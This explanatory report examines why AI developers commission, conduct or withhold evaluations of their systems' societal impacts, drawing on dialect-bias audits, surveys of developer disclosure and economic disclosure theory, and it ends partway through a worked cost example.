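# Why AI developers do or do not commission and publish independent evaluations of their systems' societal impacts

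## What a societal impact evaluation is and who can carry one out

A societal impact evaluation is a systematic assessment of how an artificial intelligence (AI) system affects people, groups, institutions or the environment. It differs from the better-known capability tests, which measure how well a system does tasks such as writing code or answering exam questions. A system can do well on those tests and still leak private data or serve some users badly. No official standard specifies which effects an evaluator should examine, or how. *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (Solaiman, Talat et al., 2023) offers a framework that could lead to such a standard. It defines social impact as the effect of a system on people and society over any period, with an emphasis on measurable harms.

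The company that builds an AI system, its developer, can evaluate the system's societal impacts itself or hire someone else to do it. Outsiders can also do it without asking the developer. Who does the evaluation matters because the developer holds most of the information about the system and usually decides how much of it the public sees.

### One question about dialect

In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) tested whether Rufus, the shopping assistant in Amazon's American app, gives worse answers to people who write in certain dialects of English. They took sample questions that Amazon had published and ran them through Multi-VALUE, a program that rewrites standard American English with the grammatical features of other dialects, in this case African American, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English.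 Then they removed capitals and punctuation and added typing errors, in stages, which gave them 720 prompts. They entered these by hand in the phone app and marked each answer for uncertainty and for error.

Prompts in African American, Indian and Singaporean English drew significantly more wrong answers than the standard versions did. The difference was especially large when prompts left out the verb "to be", as African American and Singaporean English often do. When the verb was included ("Is this jacket machine washable?"), Rufus failed on 6 of 108 prompts about a specific product, or 6%. When it was left out ("This jacket machine washable?"), Rufus failed on 25 of 36, or 69%, and searched for other products instead of answering. That gap is too wide to be due to chance. Harvey and colleagues accept that, because software wrote the dialect prompts, their result shows a bias against text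 with these features, which may differ from what actual speakers type.

Amazon could have answered the same question with less labour and more certainty. An in-house team can usually send prompts automatically, and it knows what quality the company expects of an answer. It can also look for causes, for instance in the filters that clean training data, which disproportionately remove text by or about minorities. Harvey and colleagues had to query Rufus through a phone. Rufus runs on Amazon's own model, and its system prompt, the instructions that shape every reply, is private. To test on a larger scale, they built an imitation from a different model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and a prompt they found online but could not confirm was Rufus's. The imitation matched the real Rufus more than 90% of the time on whether an answer was unsure. It had no product data, so they could not use it to check whether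 answers were right.

What outsiders can measure also depends on what the developer releases. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports on six models whose weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone can download. With the weights, a researcher can compare the probabilities a model assigns to different continuations. After a sentence in African American English, five of the six models assigned a higher probability to "I'm going to stay in my room" than to "Imma stay in my room". In *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, De Timmerman and Demeester (2026) judged closed models from Google and OpenAI by their replies. They used 100 excerpts from a collection of real conversations, which avoids the problem of artificial prompts, and found that every model wrote less African American English than the human speakers.

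### Seven dimensions, and the effects beyond them

Solaiman and colleagues identify seven dimensions that an evaluator can examine in a base system, meaning a model and its components before anyone has chosen a particular use for them. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) uses the same seven to survey published evaluations.

| Dimension | What an evaluator looks for | What an outsider can find out alone |
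|---|---|---|
| Bias, stereotypes and representational harm | Outputs that attach demeaning associations to a group | Much of it, by prompting the system |
| Cultural values and sensitive content | Hate speech, threats, material that offends in some cultures | Much of it, by prompting the system |
| Disparate performance | Lower accuracy for some languages, dialects or groups | Much of it, by prompting the system |
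| Privacy and data protection | Personal or protected data that the model repeats from its training | Some leaks, but not their full extent |
| Environmental cost | Energy use and carbon emissions from training and running the model | Estimates, which depend on hardware and location data |
| Financial cost | Spending on computing, data and staff | Rough estimates from public prices |
| Data and moderation labour | Pay, conditions and psychological support for people who label data and screen content | Little, unless the developer or its contractors open their records |

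Bias and disparate performance are easy to confuse. A model is biased when it represents a group unfavourably. Harvey and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hofmann and others showed language models paired tweets in African American and standard English, and the models linked the African American versions to lower-prestige jobs and to crime. Disparate performance means that a system works less well for some groups than for others. Rufus had this problem, although its answers did not disparage anyone. The results of experiments like Hofmann's can depend heavily on method. Harvey and colleagues searched the dataset of paired tweets and found that in over 10% of cases the African American English original contained more swear words than its standard "translation", so a model might have been reacting partly to profanity.

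An outsider evaluating privacy can try to make a model recite its training data, but needs the data itself to work out how much the model could reveal. Pricing can also disadvantage some users. Providers commonly charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and a model with little exposure to a language may split its text into more tokens, so speakers of that language pay more for the same request. Reuel and colleagues judge that only developers can report with authority on spending, infrastructure and moderation labour, but sometimes developers lack the facts too. One developer's employee told the researchers that some computing providers will not disclose a data centre's postcode, which an analyst needs to calculate emissions from energy use.

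All seven belong to base-level evaluation, which assesses a model's own properties and costs without studying a particular deployment. Society-level evaluation covers effects that appear only once people use a system. Solaiman and colleagues group these under trust and autonomy, inequality and violence, concentration of authority, labour and creativity, and the wider ecosystem. Testing how accurately a model answers exam questions in different dialects is base-level work. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) reports that, among questions models had answered correctly in standard English, accuracy on a common knowledge test fell by 7 to 20 percentage points when the wording changed to African American or Singaporean English. A society-level evaluation would examine whether speakers of those dialects get worse jobs or medical care because employers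 and clinics adopted the model.

It is also much harder, because the evaluator has to compare the world as it is with one in which nobody deployed the system. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) regard that comparison as partly a thought experiment. The Rufus study falls between the two levels because it measures disparate performance in a finished product with real customers but does not trace what harm the wrong answers caused them.

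### Who evaluates, and what the words mean

People often use "evaluation", "audit" and "impact assessment" interchangeably, as Bogen (2025) found in *Assessing AI*, a survey for the American digital-rights group the Center for Democracy & Technology. An evaluation measures a system by criteria that the evaluator fixes in advance. An audit compares a system's behaviour with a stated expectation, and *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) adds that an effective external audit must end in a determination, such as a pass or a fail. An impact assessment is a more open-ended study of what a system may do to people, and the organisation responsible for the system usually conducts it. Even specialists use the terms loosely. Harvey and colleagues, for example, call their study an audit, though they had no agreed standard for Rufus to pass.

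In a first-party evaluation, the developer's own staff do the testing. In a commissioned evaluation, the developer selects an outside body and either pays it or gives it special access. An uninvited evaluation, such as the one of Rufus, is done by outsiders who have no agreement with the developer beyond the terms that apply to any user.

The common label "third-party" doesn't show whether a developer commissioned an evaluation, and papers define the term differently. If a developer pays a consultancy to test its chatbot, *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) would normally class the consultancy as a third party. Its example is Business for Social Responsibility, a non-profit that Facebook engaged in 2018 to assess the company's effect on human rights in Myanmar. The paper adds that uninvited work by journalists and academics does not conventionally count as an audit. *Addressing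 the regulatory gap* (2024) classes the consultancy as a second party and keeps "third-party" for organisations with no contract. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) classes it as an internal auditor because it has a contract. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) uses "second-party" for another team in the same organisation or for a customer. Reuel and colleagues count everyone except the model's own provider as third-party, including a rival company that tests the model.

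An evaluator's independence matters more than its label. An independent evaluator is free from the developer's influence over scope, method, pay and publication. Even commissioned evaluations vary widely in how independent they are. Bogen compares two audits of hiring software. HireVue hired the auditing firm ORCAA and required readers to accept a legal agreement to see the report, which did not disclose how much influence HireVue had over how the findings were presented. Pymetrics worked with academics who published their contract and budget, and it had no right to edit their findings except to remove proprietary information. Other scholars still saw a conflict of interest in that arrangement.

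### From a question to a remedy

An evaluation must go through five steps before it helps anyone. First, someone decides that an evaluation should be done, and someone chooses and pays the evaluator. The evaluator then gets access to the system and the relevant records, someone publishes the result, and the developer responds, ideally by fixing any fault found. Raji and colleagues produced a similar list by comparing audit systems in finance, environmental protection, health care and other fields. Every system they surveyed gave auditors some access to confidential information, whereas outsiders who study AI products have struggled to get it.

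A developer can stop the process at most of these steps. It can choose not to ask the question, hire an evaluator to answer a narrower one, or withhold data. It can also keep the report private if the contract allows, and leave the fault unfixed unless a law or agreement requires otherwise.

Uninvited evaluators avoid part of this problem. Harvey and colleagues chose their own question and did not need permission to publish the answer. But Amazon still determined how much of the system they could access, and they point out that a chatbot's owner has no obligation to act on an outsider's findings. Commissioning the work does not remove that difficulty. Metcalf and colleagues observe that when a company orders an assessment of its effect on human rights, it both gives an account of its conduct and judges that account, because it decides which impacts to address. Defenders of the practice reply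 that the public can also judge, through censure or boycott.

The public can use an evaluation only if it can see the findings and tell what they cover. Raji and colleagues cite the facial recognition company Clearview AI, which claimed its system was completely accurate across all demographic groups when tested with a method from the American Civil Liberties Union. In making this claim, the company left out the legal disputes over how it had collected its face images.

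### Why outsiders, and why in-house teams

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue for third-party evaluation in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested. They don't count a developer's contractors as third parties. They argue that thousands of people are willing to test AI models, far more than any company employs or hires to do so. They also say that developers' staff have blind spots because they tend to come from certain places and demographic groups, often unlike the people AI harms most. Third parties also have no commercial or contractual tie to the developer, while a developer's own staff have a conflict of interest. For example, a team that finds its chatbot fails Black customers has a reason to delay a product its employer wants to sell.

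There is good evidence that outside researchers can catch a public agency's blind spots. NIST, the American standards agency, regularly tested facial recognition software for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. According to Raji and colleagues, it began measuring them only after an outside audit called Gender Shades drew attention to the problem. NIST then found that some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times more often than white men.

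Evaluators outside the company can still have a narrow perspective, though. Harvey and colleagues all work at one large American university and speak English as a primary language, and they say this shaped their focus on English dialects. Outside evaluators may also receive industry funding. Apple grants helped pay for this study, so the team is independent of Amazon but not of the technology industry.

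The argument for using many testers applies less widely than it first appears. The California report focuses on the risks of the most capable models and explicitly excludes AI's effects on labour and the environmental effects of data centres. Having many testers with different backgrounds helps when the task is to prompt a chatbot in many dialects, but it does not help measure a data centre's electricity use if none of them can read the meter.

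In-house teams have data on how a system is used, and they can test it before release, when its faults have not yet hurt anyone. Uninvited evaluators must usually wait for the launch and may not notice when a later update changes the product. Bogen adds that full access lets a team study why a system fails. Testing outputs alone can mislead, since a system may pass a statistical check for bias while still relying on a stereotype. Only the developer can fix the faults an evaluation finds. Harvey and colleagues think that training Rufus to handle sentences with a missing verb could greatly improve its service to people who write in African American or Singaporean English, but they cannot train it themselves.

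However, Bogen notes that companies may choose the methods most likely to make them look good, that their lawyers may resist putting bad results in writing, and that companies often fail to act on bad results. Their privileged access makes accurate evaluation possible, but it doesn't give the public much reason to believe the findings.

Outsiders need not produce every fact themselves. Buck, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes evaluators who generate facts from those who analyse existing evidence, and doubts that one organisation should do both. Buck is writing about safety risks, but the distinction also suits societal impacts. Outsiders can generate facts about how a system handles dialect, but to assess energy use or moderators' pay they will mostly have to check a company's records, which requires access.

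*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets out levels of such access for audits of safety and security. The lowest involves a few weeks of work through a programming interface, with limited non-public information. A more demanding level takes months and includes extensive internal documents and interviews with staff. An auditor of labour conditions would also have to speak to the people who label data and screen content, many of whom work for contractors.

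## What developers and outside researchers now report

The public learns about a model's societal impacts mainly from the documents its developer publishes at release and from later studies by outsiders. Reuel and colleagues compared how much detail these two sources give in a survey they posted in November 2025 and presented in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. The survey covers the seven base-level dimensions but not society-level effects.

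### How the survey worked

Between July and October 2025, the team gathered the release documents of 186 models from more than 50 developers. These included technical reports, system cards, blog posts and press releases. The team also gathered 248 sources that appeared after release. Outsiders wrote 211 of these, and developers wrote 17 about their own models. In the other 20, a developer tested its own model alongside its competitors'.

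To find outside studies, the team searched for papers using terms such as "stereotype", "carbon" and "labor", and kept only the peer-reviewed ones. It then added leaderboards, which are public rankings of models on a test, and papers its members already knew. It left out reports by bodies such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, which test models in cooperation with developers, because those reports focus on other dangers, such as biological weapons. So the best-known evaluations that developers arrange with outsiders mostly fall outside the seven dimensions, and most of the outside work in the survey was probably done without an invitation from developers.

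Sixteen volunteers with a background in AI research scored the reports from 0 to 3 for detail on each dimension. A report got 0 if it contained nothing about the dimension, or only a generic remark. A vague statement that the developer checks for bias got 1. A concrete result, such as a percentage on a named test, got 2, or 3 if the report described the method well enough for a reader to understand or repeat the test. The team adjusted the scale for environmental impact and financial cost, so that a report could get 1 by giving technical details, such as the type of chip and the running time, from which a reader could estimate them.

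To check whether the scores depended on who assigned them, two volunteers independently scored the same 390 items, 140 from release documents and 250 from later sources. They agreed exactly on 85% of the items and came within one point on 96%. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that equals 1 when scorers always agree and 0 when they do no better than chance, was 0.75 for release documents and 0.83 for later sources.

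However, the scale measures detail, not quality. A developer could earn a 3 by thoroughly describing a bias test that considers only men and women. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that nobody can judge an evaluation's quality until its author has described it. They also disclose that some of the team had worked on models or evaluations in the sample.

### The gap between developers and outsiders

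First-party reports averaged 0.77 and third-party reports averaged 2.64. Reuel and colleagues then used an ordinal regression, a statistical model for ordered scores, to estimate how each feature of a report changes the odds of a higher score. They controlled for the year, the type of organisation, whether the model's weights were public, and differences between developers and countries. The odds of a higher score were still about 9 times lower for first-party reports than for third-party reports on financial cost, and about 100 times lower on disparate performance.

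Reuel and colleagues' results support the gap in only six of the seven dimensions, although they write that it holds in all seven. The exception is data and moderation labour, where they found no outside results to compare developers with. The regression estimate for labour is close to zero, with a very wide margin of error.

The figures in the study's appendices let readers separate how often developers reported something from how much detail they gave when they did. In this table, an outside result is one score for one model on one dimension, so a paper that tests ten models for bias counts as ten results.

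| Dimension | Release documents with nothing on it | Average detail in the rest (0–3) | Outside results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and representational harm | 67% | 2.1 | 465 |
| Sensitive content | 50% | 1.8 | 1,388 |
| Disparate performance | 65% | 2.0 | 386 |
| Environmental cost | 59% | 1.6 | 154 |
| Privacy and data protection | 83% | 1.6 | 162 |
| Financial cost | 54% | 1.2 | 164 |
| Data and moderation labour | 92% | 1.5 | 0 |

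Only 15 of the 186 release documents (8.06%) mentioned labour. Sensitive content was covered most often, but half the documents didn't mention it.

Companies also differ widely. Google averaged 1.30 across its models, Meta 1.18, Cohere 1.00, OpenAI 0.74, Anthropic 0.51 and Mistral 0.32. xAI scored zero on every dimension for all three of its models. A company's average can hide large differences between dimensions. Meta, for example, scored 2.75 on environmental cost, where Anthropic and Mistral scored zero, but zero on labour.

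### How much of the gap comes from silence

The headline figures of 0.77 and 2.64 are not directly comparable. The team scored every release document on all seven dimensions and gave a zero for any dimension the document did not cover. It included outside studies only if they evaluated at least one dimension, and it did not give them zeros for the others. A system card therefore gets a zero for leaving out carbon emissions, but a paper on dialect bias does not.

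Of the 1,302 scores (186 releases on seven dimensions), 873, or 67%, are zeros. The average of all the scores is 0.56, compared with 1.70 for the 429 scores above zero. The published average of 0.77 is higher than 0.56, probably because it includes reports that developers issued after release. Leaving out the zeros shrinks the gap between release documents and outside studies from 2.08 points to 0.94, so dimensions that release documents don't address account for about 55% of the gap.

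The remaining 0.94 is also an imperfect measure of how much better outsiders report. A paper usually has to explain its method to pass peer review, and explaining the method is most of what a score of 3 requires. The developers' documents had no such filter and included press releases. The mix of topics matters too, since about half of the outside results concern sensitive content and only 6% concern financial cost. On financial cost, outside results average only about 1, slightly less than the release documents that covered it, so the gap there seems to come entirely from developers who reported nothing.

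Developers' own later reports are a fairer comparison with outside studies, because both entered the sample in much the same way. If 0.77 is the average of all first-party scores, these later reports average about 2, which is still below the outside studies but much closer. Reuel and colleagues also found them more thorough than the documents published at release. But they come late. OpenAI published fairness results for GPT-3.5 a year and a half after the model came out, when many people had already adopted it.

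Excluding the zeros makes the comparison of detail fairer, but the zeros still matter. Someone deciding in the week of a release whether to use a model needs to know what the developer found, and in two cases out of three the release documents contain nothing on a given dimension. A reader can't tell from a zero whether the developer skipped the test or ran it and kept the result private.

### Whether reporting is getting worse

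Reuel and colleagues report that developers disclose less than they used to, especially about environmental cost and bias. The decline is clearest for environmental cost. Weighted by the number of models, the quarterly averages are 1.71 for models released in 2022, 0.58 for 2023, 0.65 for 2024 and 0.23 for the first three quarters of 2025. The corresponding figures for bias are 0.94, 0.87, 0.58 and 0.57, so most of that decline happened by 2024.

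A change in who was releasing models may partly explain this. The sample has 17 models from 2022 and 74 from 2024, and many of the later ones came from companies that had not released one before. But individual companies also reported less. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its early models OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but mentioned such tests only vaguely for its most recent release. Reuel and colleagues see similar declines at Google and Anthropic.

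The trend reversed in the last quarter of the data. The overall average rose from 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025, the lowest since early 2022, to 0.66 in the third, the highest since early 2024. Scores rose from 0.32 to 1.09 for bias, from 0.55 to 1.36 for sensitive content, and from zero to 0.64 for privacy. The score for environmental cost fell from 0.27 to 0.18, and the score for labour stayed at zero. Only 11 models came out in that quarter, so a few thorough system cards could have produced the whole rise. The search ended in October 2025, so the study can't show whether the improvement lasted.

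### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT run a second project, the Foundation Model Transparency Index. It scores companies that make foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that others build products on. The index covers what these companies disclose about their whole business of building and selling models, including evaluations. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, published in December 2025.

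The Index has 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover the resources that went into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover how people use it and how the company oversees that use. The team asked 23 companies to report on their practices. Seven did, and the team compiled reports on six others from public documents. Two team members scored each indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time. The team then sent each company its scores and let it correct or add to the record, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

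The 13 companies averaged 41 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. The 41 and the 58 are not directly comparable, because the team kept only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged, made several of the others stricter, scored a different set of companies and had less help from them. According to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by Stanford CRFM, the centre that hosts the project, 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. Companies that prepare their own reports score about twice as high as the others, partly because they can reveal facts that no outsider could find.

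Some of the decline is real, though. Wan and colleagues found that some companies had stopped answering questions they used to answer. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gave figures for the energy use and carbon emissions of training in 2024 but withheld them in 2025. Of the nine companies scored in both years, seven scored lower in 2025. The other two improved even though the criteria had become harder. IBM rose from 64 to 95, and Writer, an American company that sells AI to businesses, rose from 56 to 72.

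The indicators closest to society-level effects are among the lowest-scoring, with companies earning on average 25% of the points for usage data and 29% for impact. Six of the 13 companies, including Google and Meta, earned nothing for usage data, and none gave detailed figures on how much people use its main model. Anthropic did better than most because it had published an analysis of a million conversations with its model Claude and another of the economic tasks people use it for. Scores for usage data and impact show no reliable trend because four of the five usage indicators and six of the seven impact indicators were new or substantially different in 2025. The first edition, in 2023, also found every company opaque about its model's effects after release.

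A company could earn all seven points for impact without studying its effects on society, such as whether its model had put anyone out of work. Six of the seven indicators concern who uses the model and in which products, and the seventh requires an assessment of the model's benefits. A company can also publish a society-level evaluation and get no credit for it. Wan and colleagues note that OpenAI has disclosed much more than Anthropic about effects on users' mental health, a subject that no indicator covers.

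The two projects rank companies quite differently:

| Company | Detail on societal impacts at release (Reuel and colleagues, 0–3) | Detail on environmental cost (Reuel and colleagues, 0–3) | Transparency Index (Wan and colleagues, 0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.30 | 1.13 | 41 |
| Meta | 1.18 | 2.75 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 0.74 | 0.29 | 35 |
| Anthropic | 0.51 | 0.00 | 46 |
| Mistral | 0.32 | 0.00 | 18 |
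| Writer | 0.14 | 0.00 | 72 |
| xAI | 0.00 | 0.00 | 14 |

Writer is the extreme case. Reuel and colleagues found almost nothing in the documents that came with one Writer model, but when Wan and colleagues asked the company directly, it told them what the model had cost and how much energy and water its training had used. Meta's position differs for another reason. The survey averages all of a company's models, so Meta still benefits from the thorough reports it published years ago, whereas the Index reflects only its flagship model in 2025. A company's score for openness about societal impacts therefore depends on which model, impact and document were assessed.

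### What only developers can disclose

Reuel and colleagues found that 82% of the outside results they collected concern bias, sensitive content or disparate performance, which outsiders can test by prompting a model. If a developer reports nothing on these topics, someone else may publish results, at least for a popular model. The survey includes 127 outside results on sensitive content for Google's models and 101 for Anthropic's, but only one for G42, a developer in the United Arab Emirates.

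A model may do well on a published test because the test questions were in its training data. None of the 13 companies in the Index adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the tests it reports. An outsider who runs a well-known bias test on a closed model therefore can't easily tell whether a good score means that the model is fair or that it was trained on the test questions.

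Companies also disclose less about training data than about any other subject. They earned 15% of the points for describing the data's properties, such as its size and languages, and eight of the 13 earned none. Only IBM named the sources it licenses data from, although the press has reported many licensing deals. This secrecy also limits what outsiders can learn about privacy.

Outsiders can measure only part of a model's environmental impact. Anyone who can download a model can run it and measure the electricity it uses. That probably explains why the survey found 18 outside results on the environmental impact of Google's models, some of which are open to download, and none for Anthropic's, which are all closed. But nobody can rerun the training of a large model, so to work out how much energy it took, outsiders need at least the type of chip and the hours it ran.

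Meta's disclosure for Llama 4, which Wan and colleagues quote, reports 7.38 million hours on chips rated at 700 watts. At that rating, the chips used at most about 5.2 million kilowatt-hours, not counting cooling and other equipment. Meta also reported training emissions of 1,999 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent based on the power grids that supplied the electricity, and zero by a second method that credits the company for buying renewable power. Because a figure given without its method could have been either number, the survey reserves its top score for reports that explain how the developer derived its result.

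Ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the key facts about the environmental impact of building their models. Some developers instead publish the energy used by an average request, but calculating the total also requires the number of requests, which companies don't disclose. IBM reported that its model cost $10 million to build and Writer reported $7 million to $8 million, but no other company in the Index gave a figure. Wan and colleagues point out that the developers whose models are thought to have used the most computing power disclose the least about it.

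The survey found few developers reporting on labour, and no outsiders. Outsiders such as journalists can interview the people who label data and screen content, but the survey accepted only peer-reviewed papers and leaderboards, so it would have missed a newspaper investigation. Interviews can't give a full account of how many people worked on a given model, in which countries and at what pay.

Developers don't always have the facts, as when a cloud provider withholds energy figures. The Index still gives a company the point if it admits that it lacks the information and names who has it. IBM and Writer both said that they lack important information about how their customers use their models, so some of their high marks for usage data may come from admitting this. Reuel and colleagues would have given a zero to a developer that said it had not run an evaluation, but they found none that said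 so.

IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing the resources behind its model, including data, labour and energy, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. The Index team argues in Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* that such differences come mainly from how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency, rather than from industry-wide pressures. IBM's example has limits, since its model is small and its customers are businesses that often want to know what they are buying, but it shows that a company can disclose this much and still sell its models.

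## Why a developer may prefer to assess itself or not to look

IBM discloses far more about its models than its competitors do and still finds buyers, which raises the question of why the others disclose less. Economists have studied the same question since the late 1970s in markets for ordinary goods, where the seller usually knows more than the buyer. Their work, known as disclosure theory, covers when a company will volunteer what it knows about its product and when it will prefer not to find out.

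### Why buyers should treat silence as bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, asked what a seller would tell buyers if it could stay silent but not lie. He imagined a seller of apples in closed boxes. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. If the label reads "at least six apples", a buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven could have charged more by writing "at least seven". If there is no label, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty. A seller who understands this does best to print the true number.

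In a process economists call unraveling, sellers with the best products disclose their quality so that buyers don't take them for average. The sellers who stay silent are now worse on average, so buyers offer them less, and the best of those then disclose too. Grossman showed that this reasoning holds even for a monopolist who never sells to the same customer twice and who would seem to have the most to gain from misleading people.

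Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached a similar result for a salesman who can conceal any of several pieces of data about a product but cannot falsify them. If communication costs nothing and the buyer can detect that something is missing, the buyer should adopt what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism" and assume the missing data are very unfavourable, so the salesman does best to reveal everything.

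By this logic, a reader who finds nothing about privacy in a system card should assume that the model leaks personal data badly, and a developer whose model doesn't leak should publish that quickly. Yet two thirds of the scores that Reuel and colleagues gave to release documents were zeros. So either most models perform terribly on most dimensions, or the argument depends on conditions that don't hold in this market.

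### Why silence survives

One condition is that buyers can easily check a claim. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can verify after the sale, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can verify because "best" has no exact meaning. A developer's figure for electricity use is like the diamond's weight, provided the use was metered. A claim that a model treats all users fairly is more like the doctor's. For some goods, Grossman suggests, a warranty can help. A carmaker that cannot prove its cars are well built can offer a warranty against breakdowns, which everyone can observe. But a chatbot that serves some groups slightly worse than others does not visibly break down, and users who see only their own answers may not notice the difference.

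The cost of disclosure can also keep a developer from publishing. Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, summarises Verrecchia's 1983 proof that when disclosure has a fixed cost, raising that cost raises the quality below which a firm stays silent. Suppose that quality is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 10, that buyers pay whatever quality they expect, and that publishing costs 1. Firms with quality below 2 stay silent, and buyers pay them 1, the average quality of the silent group. A firm at exactly 2 would also keep 1 after paying to publish, so it gains nothing by publishing. If publishing costs 2, the cut-off rises to 4. For an AI developer, the cost includes staff time and the value of any secrets revealed. An exact figure for training energy, for instance, would help competitors estimate how much computing power went into a model.

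Richarson also reports Verrecchia's later result that firms disclose more readily when their information is precise, because withholding a precise figure hurts them more. Measures of privacy risk or representational harm are often imprecise, so a developer probably loses less by withholding them.

A further obstacle to unraveling is that readers may not know whether the company has any information to hide. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, set out to explain why managers withhold facts that would not help a competitor. One answer from this line of work is that a firm with bad news can pass for a firm with no news. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, build the idea into a model of firms whose products may harm their customers. Write *h* for the expected harm from a product, and *N* for the event that the firm discloses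 nothing. Buyers then expect a silent firm's product to cause harm of

E(*h* | *N*) = *q* · E(*h*) + (1 − *q*) · E(*h* | *h* ≥ E(*h* | *N*)),

where *q* is the probability that a silent firm simply doesn't know. The formula averages the firms that never measured, whose products are ordinary, with the firms that measured and hid a bad result. A firm that knows its product's harm discloses it only if the figure is below this average.

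Suppose, again with invented numbers, that harm is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 10. If half of all firms have measured it, buyers expect a silent firm's product to cause harm of about 5.9, so a firm that has measured a harm of 7 gains by saying nothing. If 90% of firms have measured it, buyers expect about 7.6, and the same firm gains by publishing. If every firm has measured it and buyers know this, they expect 10, and Grossman's unraveling returns. Silence is therefore safest on impacts that firms rarely test, which may include labour conditions and privacy.

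A firm that hadn't looked would like to prove it, so that buyers stop suspecting it of hiding what it found. Polinsky and Shavell assume that it can't, because a private auditor can't discover everything a company knows. A government has a better chance, since it can compel testimony under oath.

Readers may be too trusting when a seller withholds information, even if they know the seller has it. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game in which one player had private information and chose whether to show it to another. The informed players showed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected the other player to react, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many of the other players were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated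 feedback about their mistakes. People who choose an AI system seldom get such feedback on societal impacts, because they may never learn what the developer left out.

The theory also assumes that buyers care about the information withheld. In its models, harm falls on the customer, who pays less for a product that seems dangerous. Much of the harm that a societal impact evaluation examines falls on other people, such as workers who screen violent content or residents near a power plant. A company that buys access to an AI model may know that the developer's silence on labour is a bad sign and still pay the same price.

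### How a duty to publish can discourage testing

Requiring developers to publish whatever they find may not lead them to disclose more about their systems' societal impacts, because they can comply by not looking for any.

Polinsky and Shavell compare two disclosure rules for a firm deciding whether to pay for a study of its product's risks. Under mandatory disclosure it must publish any result, while under voluntary disclosure it can withhold a bad one. More firms commission studies under voluntary disclosure, because a study is worth more to them. A firm that learns bad news earns more if it can keep quiet. A firm that learns nothing earns less than it would under mandatory disclosure, because buyers suspect it of hiding a bad result, so it has more reason to look for good news that would dispel that suspicion.

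Either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can leave society better off. A duty to disclose gives buyers everything that firms know, but firms then know less. Firms are already likely to investigate too little, because part of the benefit of better information goes to their customers. Under mandatory disclosure, a study is worth exactly half as much to the firm as to society when demand falls in a straight line as price rises. Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple rule for when one regime is better.

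However, the case for voluntary disclosure looks weaker for AI. In the model, extra testing helps the public only when firms choose to publish favourable results, but the public most needs the unfavourable ones. The model also omits a benefit of private testing, because it assumes that firms set their level of care before they learn how harmful the product is. An AI developer that finds a fault privately can often repair it, which helps users even if nobody outside the company learns of it.

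Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that voluntary disclosure makes people spend too much on information, since some of it only helps them strike a better bargain, and concluded that society gains by making sellers disclose. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* replies that this conclusion depends on buyer and seller starting out equally informed. If the seller knows more before investigating, mandatory disclosure no longer produces the ideal result. AI developers are in this position because they know their data, customers and past failures before any formal study begins.

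A government could avoid this problem by requiring the study as well as its publication. Polinsky and Shavell agree that this would work if regulators knew exactly which studies to require, but they doubt that regulators know this. American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one. Mattress makers must test how their products withstand flames for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is poisonous. Similarly, a rule requiring a specific bias test would leave a developer free to skip any others.

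### A worked example

In an invented example that combines these incentives, a developer is deciding whether to study how its chatbot treats speakers of different dialects. It thinks the result has a 0.4 chance of being bad. If the public learns of a bad result, the developer loses 10, in millions of dollars or any other unit. A good result is worth 3 if the developer's own staff produced it and 5 if an independent evaluator did, because buyers trust independent results more. The in-house study costs 0.5 and the independent study costs 1. If the developer hides a bad in-house result, the result has a 0.2 chance of leaking.

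| Choice | Calculation | Expected value to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| No study | No gain and no cost | 0 |
| In-house study, bad result kept private | 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 10 − 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Independent study, publication guaranteed | 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 10 − 1 | −2 |
| In-house study, publication required | 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 10 − 0.5 | −2.7 |
| Independent study, bad result kept private | 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 10 − 1 | 1.2 |

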